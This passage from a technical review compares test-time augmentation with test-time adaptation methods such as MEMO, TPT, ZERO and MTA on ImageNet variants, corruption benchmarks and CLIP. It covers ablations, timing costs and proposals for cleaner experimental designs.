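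The largest gap favours MEMO. For the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on billions of Instagram images, averaging reduced the error from 54.9% to 49.1%, and MEMO reduced it to 43.2%. Zhang and colleagues left batch-norm adjustment out of MEMO because it made this network worse, so the 5.9-point lead must come from the gradient step or from predicting on the original image. They suggest that MEMO may work particularly well with large-scale pretraining, although this is only one network.

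*ImageNet-Hard* shows how much the result of averaging depends on the crops. Using ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, it compares a single central crop with an average over the standard ten crops and an average over a large set of enlarged crops from nine positions. The enlarged crops were selected with the help of ImageNet labels. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

| Test set | Single crop | Average of ten crops | Average of enlarged crops |
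|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 9.64% | 9.67% | 14.29% |
| ObjectNet | 30.89% | 24.97% | 33.92% |
| ImageNet-R | 41.29% | 43.28% | 40.06% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 26.83% | 28.76% | 20.89% |

ObjectNet contains photographs of objects with controlled viewpoints and backgrounds. Enlarged crops helped on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, while ten crops helped on the two sets with drawings and other renditions. No single set of crops suited all four kinds of shift. In ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the most useful part of the picture is usually near the centre, and enlarging it removes distracting background. Drawings often have little texture, so the model needs the overall shape, which an enlarged crop may cut off.

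The rule for combining the crops' predictions also matters. Scoring each class by its highest confidence across the enlarged crops gave 24.69% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 14.29% for averaging. On ordinary ImageNet images, the same rule did worse than a single crop. A few crops that show the object clearly may be enough to identify an ImageNet-A image, and averaging dilutes their predictions with those from many uninformative crops.

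A single better crop can improve accuracy more than averaging or adaptation. Enlarging each ImageNet-A image and keeping its centre raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues' averaging gained 1.6 points on a ResNet-50, and MEMO gained 0.9. Part of the larger gain probably comes from the filter used to build ImageNet-A, which selected images the network misclassified, because a new framing can change those predictions.

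*ImageNet-Hard* also tested MEMO with random enlarged crops. On ImageNet-R, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.17% to 40.81%, although averaging over enlarged crops had lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy. Because MEMO predicts on the original image, it may be able to use crops that are unsuitable for averaging. However, the two experiments used different networks and crops, so their results don't establish this.

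### Corruption studies since 2022

Researchers have repeatedly tested MEMO since then, but seldom alongside averaging. Yu and colleagues compared 13 adaptation methods at the highest corruption severity, without an averaging baseline. Their results for single-image methods, given as accuracy, were:

| Test set | Single pass | Single-image batch-norm adjustment | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.49% | 69.71% | 69.00% |
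| CIFAR-100-C | 53.55% | 55.37% | 59.06% |
| ImageNet-C | 18.16% | 24.11% | 24.78% |

MEMO was clearly better than the adjustment only on CIFAR-100-C. Methods that learn from a stream of test images did much better on ImageNet-C, where the best reached 48.31%.

MEMO is also slow. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), it took 508.4 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images, compared with 3.4 seconds for the unmodified model and 25.3 for AdaContrast, which adapts over many images. The other adaptation methods in that study were more accurate than MEMO on most datasets, with ImageNet-R the exception. That study has no timings for averaging, but in Zhang and colleagues' own timings on ResNet-50 with four copies, averaging took 0.063 seconds per image and MEMO took 0.104.

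Few corruption studies from 2025 and 2026 test plain averaging. *SPeaR* (2026) compares its method with Tent and other adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) examines every corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C separately, but compares three adaptation methods only with the unmodified model. *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) and *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) both include MEMO as a baseline, but not averaging. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is therefore still the main evidence on averaging for ordinary classifiers on corrupted images, though its networks are several years old.

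Averaging can still be useful under corruption when the goal is a set of labels instead of a single answer. Conformal prediction returns such a set, designed to include the correct label with a chosen probability. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) applied conformal prediction to a ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet images. Adding test-time augmentation made the sets smaller under every corruption tested, without making them less likely to include the correct label. Smaller sets don't imply higher accuracy, because their size also depends on how the model ranks the classes below its top answer.

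The closest recent substitutes for an averaging baseline come from studies of CLIP. *BATCLIP* (2024) tested VTE, an ensemble over altered copies, at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. VTE reached 25.60% accuracy, compared with 24.87% for prompt tuning. Its 4.7-point lead on pixelation accounts for over 40% of the total difference across the 15 corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, *Uniformity First* (2025) measured 60.92% accuracy for ZERO, which votes over confident copies, and 62.50% for MTA, another method that combines copies without training. *SS-TPT* (2026) includes a plain average of logits with no adaptation, but tests it on images altered by an attacker instead of common corruptions.

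## Comparisons on vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP process both images and text. Comparisons of tuned methods with methods that only combine predictions over copies are more common in research on these models than in the corruption studies. On ImageNet and its shifted versions, a vote over the copies with the most confident predictions beats test-time prompt tuning, mainly because of a large lead on ImageNet-A. Prompt tuning is slightly better on datasets with finely divided classes. On heavily corrupted images, prompt tuning barely improves accuracy and voting lowers it.

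### How CLIP matches images to class names

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on image-caption pairs gives an image and its caption similar embeddings.

To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". If v is the image's embedding and t_k the text embedding for class k, the predicted probabilities are

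p(y = k | x) = exp(cos(v, t_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(v, t_j)/τ),

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Suppose the similarities are 0.28 for cat and 0.26 for dog. With τ = 0.01, cat gets a probability of 0.88. With τ = 0.001, it gets practically all of the probability.

The user can change the classes by writing new names, without training on labelled examples. This is zero-shot classification, which produces the single-pass predictions in the comparisons below. Unless stated otherwise, the results are for CLIP ViT-B/16, whose image encoder is a vision transformer.

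### Test-time prompt tuning

*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced test-time prompt tuning (TPT), the version of MEMO that adjusts only CLIP's text prompt. The usual batch has 64 images, the original and 63 altered copies. TPT keeps the 10% whose predictions have the lowest entropy, averages their probabilities and takes a gradient step to lower the entropy of that average. It then classifies the original image with the adjusted prompt.

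Shu and colleagues select copies with confident predictions because a random crop may have removed the object. They tune the prompt because changing CLIP's own weights could distort the features it learned in training. The embeddings of the original and its copies stay the same, so the copies can affect the answer only by changing the text embeddings. Shu and colleagues measured an average gain of 3.6 points over the hand-written prompt on the shifted versions of ImageNet, and a gain of 6.9 points on ImageNet-A.

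### ZERO's procedure

Farina and colleagues designed ZERO after finding that prompt tuning rarely changes the averaged answer. It omits the tuning and works as follows:

1. Make 64 copies of the image with random crops and horizontal flips.
2. Classify each copy with the ordinary prompt.
3. Keep the 10% of copies with the lowest entropy, which is six copies.
4. Give each of these one vote for its most probable class.
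5. Answer with the class that has the most votes.

The name refers to the temperature, τ. As τ approaches zero, the probability of each copy's top class approaches one, so averaging the probabilities amounts to counting votes.

With only six votes, ties can occur. The program then goes through the discarded copies, from most to least confident, until one prediction breaks the tie. Farina and colleagues tried several other rules, including a random choice, and none was consistently better.

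### Overconfidence on the copies

Voting is used because CLIP's confidence on the selected copies is unreliable. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of predictions made with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping predictions by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

On the original images, this error was below 0.1 for ImageNet and all four shifted versions. On the selected copies it was much larger, always because CLIP was too confident. Accuracy on the copies was about the same as on the originals or higher, with the largest improvement on ImageNet-A. Farina and colleagues concluded that the copies' top classes were still useful but their probabilities were misleading.

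Voting keeps a few confident mistakes from outweighing the predictions on the other copies. But if the confidence is justified, voting throws away useful information.

The measurements don't establish that altering the images causes the overconfidence. The selected copies are the ones on which CLIP is most confident out of 64, so its confidence on them would tend to be too high even if it were well calibrated across all 64. For example, if confidence varied randomly around 0.6 and accuracy were always 60%, CLIP's confidence on the top six copies might average 0.8, but it would still be right only 60% of the time. Measuring calibration on randomly chosen copies would separate the effect of altering the images from that of selection. Voting may be a sensible remedy whether the cause is alteration or selection.

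### Results on ImageNet and its shifted versions

Farina and colleagues ran ZERO with the same number of copies and the same selection threshold as TPT, without tuning either setting. They averaged ZERO's results over three random seeds. The "several prompts" columns use a collection of hand-written prompts for each class instead of a single prompt.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | TPT | ZERO | Zero-shot, several prompts | ZERO, several prompts |
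|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.73% | 68.98% | 69.06% | 68.34% | 70.93% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.87% | 54.77% | 61.35% | 49.89% | 64.06% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.86% | 63.45% | 64.13% | 61.88% | 65.16% |
| ImageNet-R | 73.98% | 77.06% | 77.28% | 77.65% | 80.75% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.09% | 47.94% | 48.29% | 48.24% | 50.32% |
| Mean | 59.11% | 62.44% | 64.02% | 61.20% | 66.24% |

ZERO beat TPT on all five sets, but over four fifths of its average lead comes from ImageNet-A. On the other four sets, the lead averages 0.33 points. ZERO may do well on ImageNet-A because a few crops that show the object clearly can be enough to identify the image, as the earlier experiments with enlarged crops suggested.

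Better text prompts also help. CLIP with several prompts and no altered copies was more accurate than TPT on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. ZERO gained about five points over zero-shot CLIP whether it used one prompt or several, so the benefits of better prompts and of voting seem largely separate.

ZERO also did well against more elaborate methods. In one group of comparisons, the methods started from MaPLe, a version of CLIP with prompts learned from labelled images. On the four shifted sets, ZERO averaged 65.44%, compared with 62.31% for TPT and 63.55% for PromptAlign, which also matches the test image's features to statistics from the training data.

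The other group paired CLIP ViT-B/16 with the larger ViT-L/14. RLCF, a tuned method, used the larger model to reward good predictions by the smaller one. ZERO used the smaller model to select copies and the larger one to vote. ZERO averaged 73.31% over all five datasets, compared with 72.32% for the best version of RLCF and 70.66% for a single pass through the larger model. RLCF was slightly ahead on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

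Unlike a plain average, ZERO discards 90% of the copies and counts votes instead of averaging probabilities. Its results show that these gains don't require tuning, but the result tables include no plain average over all 64 copies, so they don't show whether unfiltered averaging would be enough. ZERO also takes its final answer from the copies, while TPT takes it from the original image.

### Fine-grained datasets and satellite images

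The second group of tests covers nine datasets. Some have closely related classes, such as pet breeds, car models or aircraft variants, and others contain textures, scenes or human actions. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 65.98%, ZERO 66.84% and TPT 67.22%. TPT was ahead on seven datasets and ZERO on the other two, cars and aircraft. Both methods used the same CLIP model, prompt wording and selection threshold, so this is fairly direct evidence that tuning did better here, though the methods also differ in their readout.

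With several prompts, ZERO reached a mean of 67.44% and overtook TPT, which cannot use several prompts at once. Zero-shot CLIP with several prompts reached 66.84%, the same mean as ZERO with one prompt, so voting over copies added only 0.6 points.

On pets, both methods reduced accuracy, from 88.25% to 87.23% for TPT and 86.74% for ZERO. TPT may lose less in such cases because its final prediction uses the original image, so poor copies affect that prediction only through the prompt.

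Farina and colleagues left EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, out of the average and discussed it separately as a case where test-time adaptation in general fails.

| Starting point | Zero-shot | TPT | ZERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one prompt | 42.01% | 42.86% | 39.60% |
| CLIP, several prompts | 50.42% | – | 43.77% |
| MaPLe | 48.06% | 47.80% | 41.05% |

ZERO fails more clearly than prompt tuning on EuroSAT. It lost between 2.4 and 7.0 points, while TPT gained 0.85 with one prompt and lost 0.26 with MaPLe. Including EuroSAT in the average for CLIP with one prompt would increase TPT's lead over ZERO from 0.38 points to 0.67.

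Farina and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The first is that crops and flips of a satellite image look much alike, so they provide little new information. The second is that CLIP is less accurate on the selected copies than on the originals. Only the second can explain ZERO's losses, because if the copies were merely uninformative, CLIP would give nearly all of them the same answer as the original and accuracy would hardly change.

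### Time and memory

On ImageNet, TPT took 0.57 seconds per image and used 17.66 GB of graphics memory, while ZERO took 0.06 seconds and used 1.40 GB. TPT needs so much more because it changes the prompt for every image, which means running all 1,000 class descriptions through the text encoder again and backpropagating through it. ZERO computes the text embeddings once and reuses them, though it still runs the image encoder on every copy.

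Gradient steps take less time when the text stays fixed. In the two-model comparison, RLCF with three steps took 1.20 seconds per image when it tuned the prompt and 0.18 seconds when it tuned the image encoder. ZERO took 0.08 seconds. The tenfold difference between TPT and ZERO therefore depends heavily on the number of classes and on which part of CLIP the method tunes.

### MTA and the cluster of copies

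*On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) introduces MTA, which combines the copies' image embeddings before classification. It finds the point where the embeddings cluster most densely, then compares that point with the text embeddings.

The search uses an algorithm called mean shift. If v_i is the embedding of copy i and m the current estimate of the cluster's centre, one step replaces m with

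m ← Σ_i w_i K(v_i − m) v_i / Σ_i w_i K(v_i − m).

The function K gives more weight to copies close to m. The other weight, w_i, is an "inlierness score" for how well copy i fits with the rest. MTA alternates between updating the centre and the scores, and copies with similar predictions raise each other's scores. A crop that shows only background is likely to lie far from the cluster and receive little weight. But if most crops show background, the cluster may be in the wrong place.

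MTA doesn't need a fixed cut-off such as ZERO's 10%. It leaves CLIP's weights and prompt unchanged, so it is a form of test-time augmentation that uses a weighted average of embeddings. Zanella and Ben Ayed tested it on 15 datasets and concluded that it surpasses prompt tuning without the computationally intensive training step. A later benchmark supports this on shifted versions of ImageNet but not on fine-grained datasets.

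### A common benchmark for more than 20 methods

Huang and colleagues implemented more than 20 methods for CLIP in one codebase, and the table shows a selection. "Natural shifts" is the mean over the four shifted versions of ImageNet, and "fine-grained" is the mean over ten datasets, including EuroSAT. The ImageNet-C results are for its highest severity level.

| Method | Gradient step | Uses earlier test images | Natural shifts | Fine-grained | ImageNet-C |
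|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | no | no | 57.20% | 63.76% | 25.51% |
| ZERO | no | no | 60.93% | 64.11% | 22.95% |
| MTA | no | no | 60.77% | 64.86% | 25.42% |
| TPT | yes | no | 59.91% | 64.99% | 25.55% |
| TPS | yes | no | 63.01% | 65.17% | 27.43% |
| OnZeta | no | yes | 59.86% | 69.39% | 29.38% |
| DeYO | yes | yes | 57.86% | 64.33% | 34.98% |

The results for TPT and ZERO are similar to those in Farina and colleagues' tests. ZERO leads by one point on natural shifts, almost all of it from ImageNet-A. TPT leads by 0.9 points on fine-grained datasets, and EuroSAT accounts for over half of the difference. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the two are nearly equal on natural shifts, at 42.86% for ZERO and 42.74% for TPT, while TPT's lead on fine-grained datasets grows to 1.2 points. ZERO and MTA beat TPT on ImageNet-A with all four image encoders tested.

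ZERO's accuracy on ImageNet-A was 56.08% in Huang and colleagues' tests, compared with 61.35% in the original paper. Huang and colleagues made the copies with AugMix and kept the most confident 30%, whereas Farina and colleagues used crops and flips and kept 10%. The different copies could explain part of the gap, since switching from AugMix to simple crops and flips raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 1.7 points for TPT and 3.5 for TPS.

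TPS is the strongest evidence that tuning helps on natural shifts. It learns a small offset to each class's text embedding, starting over for every image, and keeps both encoders fixed. It beat ZERO by 2.1 points on natural shifts, but the conditions were unequal because TPS used text embeddings built from several templates and from descriptions written by GPT-4, while ZERO used "a photo of a" and a looser selection threshold.

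The gain from TPS doesn't come only from better text. In an ablation, *Just Shift It* (2025) found that the learned shift raised average accuracy by more than four points on natural shifts, whichever text embeddings it started from, but by at most one point on datasets from other domains. These gains are measured against zero-shot CLIP with the same text, so they don't show whether TPS would beat a vote with that text.

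With crops and flips, TPS reached 62.00% on ImageNet-A, 64.80% on ImageNet-V2 and 79.30% on ImageNet-R. In Farina and colleagues' tests, ZERO with several prompts reached 64.06%, 65.16% and 80.75% on the same datasets. This comparison is rough, since it spans studies that used different texts, but it doesn't suggest that tuning is better once both methods have more than a single basic prompt.

### Noise and information from other images

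ZERO's low accuracy on ImageNet-C comes mainly from the three types of noise. Gaussian noise reduced zero-shot CLIP's accuracy to 13.25%, and ZERO lowered this to 3.78%. Shot noise and impulse noise gave similar results, and together the three account for about three quarters of ZERO's average loss. TPT also lost accuracy under noise, but less, scoring 8.86% under Gaussian noise. Under reduced contrast, however, ZERO raised accuracy from 17.09% to 23.46%.

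This reverses the pattern on CIFAR-10-C, where plain averaging helped most with noise and did harm under reduced contrast. The networks, images and rules for combining copies all differ, so the cause is unclear. CLIP may be most confident on the noisy copies it misclassifies, in which case selecting by confidence would keep the wrong ones. Averaging all the copies under each type of noise would test this.

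DeYO did best on corrupted images. Like Tent, it tunes normalisation layers on batches of test images and keeps its updates from one batch to the next. Its 12-point lead over ZERO therefore reflects both tuning and information from other images, which neither ZERO nor TPT uses.

Information from other test images can also help without gradient steps. OnZeta adjusts its predictions as it processes the test set, partly by estimating how common each class is, and had the highest fine-grained accuracy in the benchmark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a stream of images can reveal how unfamiliar classes are distributed, while copies of a single image cannot supply missing knowledge about them. OnZeta also used seven prompt templates, so part of its lead may come from better text prompts.

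### Tuning the image encoder and combining tuning with voting

Imam, Gani and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization*, tuned the image encoder instead of the prompt. Their method, TTL, adds small trainable matrices to the encoder's last three layers. It uses all 64 copies but gives more weight to confident ones. TTL averaged 64.29% on ImageNet and its four shifted versions, compared with 62.33% for TPT. That is close to ZERO's 64.02%, but zero-shot CLIP scored 57.71% in the TTL study and 59.11% in Farina and colleagues' tests, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Imam and colleagues did not compare TTL with any method that combines copies without tuning.

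Voting cannot correct a mistake that most copies share. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a green sleeping bag on grass. Many crops emphasise the green colour, long shape and outdoor background, which also fit the class "tank", so CLIP may classify most copies as "tank". Lowering marginal entropy would then increase CLIP's confidence in the wrong class.

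Selecting confident copies doesn't solve this problem. Yun and colleagues argue that low entropy indicates strong evidence for the correct class, because a large lead for that class gives it a high probability. But a large lead for a wrong class also produces low entropy, as when CLIP confidently mislabels a crop "tank".

Yun and colleagues' method takes a vote over the copies that the model classifies confidently to choose a few candidate classes. It then covers parts of the image to find the regions that support more than one candidate, and tunes the prompt until those regions support none of them. A second vote among the candidates decides the answer. Yun and colleagues describe the results as competitive with the best existing methods. Comparing the two votes on the same copies would show how much of the accuracy comes from tuning.

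## Experiments that separate augmentation from adaptation

MEMO differs from test-time augmentation in its weights, in how the final prediction is made, and often in its batch-norm statistics, so comparing their accuracy can't show which difference matters. Experiments that change fewer things suggest that the batch-norm adjustment produces most of MEMO's improvement on corrupted images for ResNet-50 networks, but little of it for a vision transformer. On CLIP, a gradient step clearly improves the prediction on the original image but leaves the accuracy of the averaged prediction almost unchanged.

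### A crossed design

One can separate the weights from the readout by testing every combination of the two. Let A(θ, x) be the accuracy of the original model on the original images, and A(θ, p̄) the accuracy of its averaged predictions. For the adapted model, θ′ replaces θ. The gradient step then has two effects:

effect on the original image = A(θ′, x) − A(θ, x)

effect on the average = A(θ′, p̄) − A(θ, p̄).

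Suppose the single-pass prediction is right on 70% of images, and both the averaged prediction and the adapted prediction are right on 75%. If the adapted average also scores 75%, the adaptation step adds nothing for anyone who already averages over copies. If it scores 79%, the step adds something beyond averaging. Researchers can't distinguish these cases without measuring the adapted average.

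Every arm that uses copies should use the same copies of each image, because a new random draw can change some answers by itself. Another arm should compute the gradient step from the original image alone, with the same optimiser and trainable weights, to show whether copies are necessary for the adaptation.

Any batch-norm adjustment should apply to every arm or to none, and ideally the experiment would include both versions. The adjustment can increase error, as it did on ImageNet-A, where the error of the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images rose from 54.9% to 58.9%. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* compares a gradient-free batch-norm method with Tent and with EATA, a variant of Tent that updates only on images it classifies as reliable and non-redundant. That comparison shows what entropy minimisation adds to new normalisation statistics.

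The arms also need equal tuning. For MEMO, Zhang and colleagues searched over learning rates, one or two gradient steps, a threshold for skipping the update and the weight of the stored batch-norm statistics. For RVT*-small, the network on which MEMO gained most on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, they also searched optimisers and weight decay. Averaging has settings to tune too, such as the type of copy and whether to include the original. Zhang and colleagues gave their averaging baseline the same AugMix copies as MEMO and report no separate search for it.

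### McNemar's test

Two methods tested on the same images usually give the same answer on most of them. McNemar's test compares the methods using only the images on which exactly one of them is right. If b is the number of images that only the first method classifies correctly and c the number that only the second does, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the methods are equally accurate, each of these images is equally likely to favour either method, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When b + c is small, one can calculate the exact probability as for a series of coin tosses.

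Suppose one method beats another by 0.4 percentage points on 10,000 images. If the first method alone is right on b = 120 images and the second alone is right on c = 80, McNemar's statistic is 8, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If b = 1,020 and c = 980, the lead is the same but the statistic is only 0.8, which chance could easily produce. The two error rates alone don't distinguish these cases.

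The counts are useful in themselves because averaging can turn many correct answers into wrong ones even when overall accuracy rises, as Shanmugam and colleagues found. But the test covers only one trained model and one draw of copies. Measuring how much the result varies with the random crops requires repeating the experiment with new draws.

### MEMO's gain, one component at a time

Zhang and colleagues report enough arms to build up MEMO in steps on ImageNet-C. The table gives the mCE after each addition.

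| Network | Unmodified | Batch-norm adjustment | Plus entropy step without copies | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | 74.8 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| RVT*-small | 49.4 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 40.6 |

For the standard ResNet-50, the batch-norm adjustment accounts for 5.3 of the 6.8 points that MEMO gains. The entropy step on the original image adds 1.0, and using copies adds only 0.5. The adjustment accounts for over 60% of the gain for the other two ResNet-50 networks. On RVT*-small, the adjustment and the entropy step without copies together gain only 1.5 points, and the change to full MEMO adds 7.3.

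The adjustment matters less on ImageNet-R. It provides 2.8 of MEMO's 5.1-point improvement for the standard ResNet-50, and 1.2 of 8.5 for RVT*-small.

With this way of dividing the credit, each step's share depends on which step is added first. Suppose the batch-norm adjustment alone would correct six errors, the gradient step alone five, and both together seven. The adjustment gets credit for six corrections if it is added first, leaving one for the gradient step, but only two if it is added second. Measuring the effect of order for the ResNet-50 networks would require MEMO's error without the batch-norm adjustment, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

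The last step in the table may also change more than whether copies are used. The arm without copies is a version of Tent with a batch of one image. Tent normally updates only the normalisation layers, and Zhang and colleagues generally ran it with stochastic gradient descent. MEMO updates all the weights, and on RVT*-small it uses AdamW. When Tent adapted RVT*-small on batches of 64 images, updating all the weights lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 46.8 to 44.7 but raised the error on ImageNet-R from 50.7% to 74.1%. Some of the 7.3-point gain could therefore come from the optimiser or the choice of which weights to update.

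An independent test in *GDA* (2024) also found that MEMO does more than correct normalisation statistics. Averaged over four groups of corruptions, accuracy was 38.19% for the standard model, 39.03% with batch-norm adaptation and 41.40% with MEMO. Under blur, batch-norm adaptation lowered accuracy from 30.45% to 28.79%, while MEMO raised it to 34.31%. The two methods were almost equal on weather corruptions. Batch-norm adaptation used whole batches with the same corruption, information that was unavailable to MEMO. The test did not include simply averaging predictions over altered copies.

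### The missing averaging arms

Zhang and colleagues report no results for two arms of the crossed design, averaging after adaptation and averaging with the batch-norm adjustment. On ImageNet-C with the standard ResNet-50, MEMO beats averaging by 8.0 points of mCE, and the adjustment alone beats averaging by 6.5. Much of MEMO's lead might therefore disappear if averaging had the same adjustment.

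Assuming that the separate gains from averaging and the batch-norm adjustment add up gives a rough estimate of the error when both are used. On ImageNet-R, the standard ResNet-50 has an error of 63.9%. Averaging lowers it by 2.6 points and the adjustment by 2.8, for an estimate of 58.5%, slightly lower than MEMO's 58.8%. The table repeats this calculation for the other networks and test sets, with each cell giving the estimate followed by MEMO's result.

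| Network | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (error) | ImageNet-A (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.6 / 69.9 | 58.5% / 58.8% | 97.8% / 99.1% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 52.9 / 49.8 | 49.0% / 49.2% | 92.8% / 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | 71.9 / 69.1 | 60.8% / 59.4% | 88.7% / 89.0% |
| RVT*-small | 51.6 / 40.6 | 47.8% / 43.8% | 69.4% / 69.8% |

If the gains were additive, averaging with the adjustment would beat MEMO for all four networks on ImageNet-A and for two of them on ImageNet-R. MEMO would still lead on ImageNet-C, by about three points for the ResNet-50 networks and 11 for RVT*-small. These estimates overstate the combined gain if both changes correct the same images, and understate it if the adjustment makes the model better at classifying altered copies.

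Medeiros tested a procedure similar to averaging with batch-norm adjustment on small medical images, where it helped on blood cells but hurt on colorectal tissue. The procedure differs from MEMO's single-image adjustment because Medeiros re-estimated the batch-norm statistics from altered test inputs before the evaluation. Still, the results show that the combined effect of averaging and batch-norm correction need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

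Copies can also improve the normalisation statistics, even when their own predictions are not used. In *SITA*, Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021) calculated batch-norm statistics from the original image and two altered copies, giving the original half the weight. They mixed these with the stored statistics and classified the original image, without a gradient step. For comparison, they also averaged predictions over copies made the same way. The table gives accuracy, with the two corruption sets at their highest severity.

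| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 61.4% | 20.5% | 35.4% |
| Averaged prediction | 61.3% | 20.5% | 35.2% |
| Batch-norm statistics from the original | 65.1% | 24.5% | 38.4% |
| Batch-norm statistics from the original and copies | 71.8% | 25.0% | 39.5% |

Averaging predictions brought no improvement here, but using the same kind of copies to estimate statistics appeared to help. On CIFAR-10-C, the method with copies beat the ordinary single-image adjustment by 6.7 points. That gain could also come from the weighting, because the method with copies gave the test statistics 30% of the weight and the method without them gave about 6%. On ImageNet-C, where the method with copies gave them 10%, the improvement was only half a point.

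The copies combined colour changes, rotation, reflection and flips, including vertical flips. Leaving out vertical flips lowered accuracy with copies to 68.8% on CIFAR-10-C. An upside-down picture may be hard to classify but still help estimate the mean and spread of the activations. Two heavily altered copies are also a weak test of averaging, and Zhang and colleagues found a clear benefit on CIFAR-10-C with 32 milder ones.

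Khurana and colleagues also tested Tent on single images, with five gradient steps per image. Tent scored 55.9% on CIFAR-10-C, and a method that also ignores the stored statistics but takes no gradient steps scored 55.8%. This small difference agrees with the small effect of MEMO's entropy step without copies, though Tent started from unreliable statistics in this test.

### Changing the objective and the copies

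As described earlier, replacing marginal entropy with mean entropy made little difference to MEMO. These are the results for RVT*-small:

| Objective | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (error) | ImageNet-A (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.4 | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| Marginal entropy | 40.6 | 43.8% | 69.8% |
| Mean entropy | 41.2 | 44.2% | 69.7% |

Minimising mean entropy achieves 8.2 of MEMO's 8.8-point gain on ImageNet-C. The arm without copies minimises the same kind of entropy, but on only one image. Either the copies provide a much better learning signal, or the differences in optimiser and trainable weights matter.

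On CIFAR-10-C, mean entropy and pairwise cross-entropy both gave an error of 20.0%, compared with 19.6% for MEMO and 19.9% for averaging without adaptation. Zhang and colleagues tested the alternatives with the settings they had chosen for marginal entropy, so separate tuning might have removed these small differences.

Replacing AugMix with ordinary crops and flips raised MEMO's error on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it by 0.1 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. ResNet-26 had been trained with crops and flips, so these copies resembled its training images. AugMix may produce more useful variation when the test images are corrupted. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for averaging predictions over the crops and flips, so it is unclear whether the choice of copies affects adaptation and averaging equally.

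### The November 2026 audit

Sukumar and Thayasiyam applied their design, which reuses the same copies and changes one stage at a time, to CLIP. They measured the effects of selecting confident copies, combining their predictions and taking a gradient step. On ImageNet-A, the effects were:

| Stage | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Selecting copies | +18.94 points |
| Combining predictions | +2.13 points |
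| Gradient step | −0.03 points |

Taking the gradient step made no significant difference by McNemar's test. Other ways of combining predictions gained at most 0.20 points over averaging, so the 2.13-point gain presumably comes from using several selected copies instead of one.

Selection improves accuracy by more than the total gain over a single pass, because it also repairs damage caused by the crops. Sukumar and Thayasiyam describe accuracy rising from roughly 40% to 59%. CLIP's single-pass accuracy on ImageNet-A is 47.87%. If 40% is the accuracy of the average over all the copies, plain averaging over these crops does about eight points worse than a single pass, probably because many of the crops miss the object.

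Entropy is still a poor guide to which copies are right when the average is wrong. To test this, Sukumar and Thayasiyam looked at images where the averaged prediction was wrong but at least one copy received the correct label. These "reducible" errors made up 49 to 73% of all errors. For each image, they calculated how often a correct copy had lower entropy than an incorrect one. This measure, called AUC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

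| Images | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| Reducible errors | 0.503 | 0.501 |

The method of choosing these images could by itself have produced the low values. Confident predictions often agree and strongly influence the average, so when the average is wrong, they are more likely to be wrong too. To avoid this bias, Sukumar and Thayasiyam randomly split the copies of each image in half, using one half to identify reducible errors and the other to calculate the AUC. The results were almost the same without the split.

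Selecting copies by entropy was slightly better than choosing them at random. On reducible errors, its accuracy was 20.15%, compared with 17.17% for random selection. An oracle, which uses the correct labels to choose copies, reached 84.03%, so entropy captured only about 4.5% of the possible improvement over random selection.

The oracle's accuracy is very hard to match, because with 64 copies a few may receive the correct label by luck. If a model guessed independently and uniformly among ImageNet-A's 200 classes, at least one of 64 guesses would be right for about 27% of images. Real predictions are neither independent nor uniform, but the calculation shows that a correct prediction doesn't always mean the copy contains useful evidence. The oracle's lead is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could achieve.

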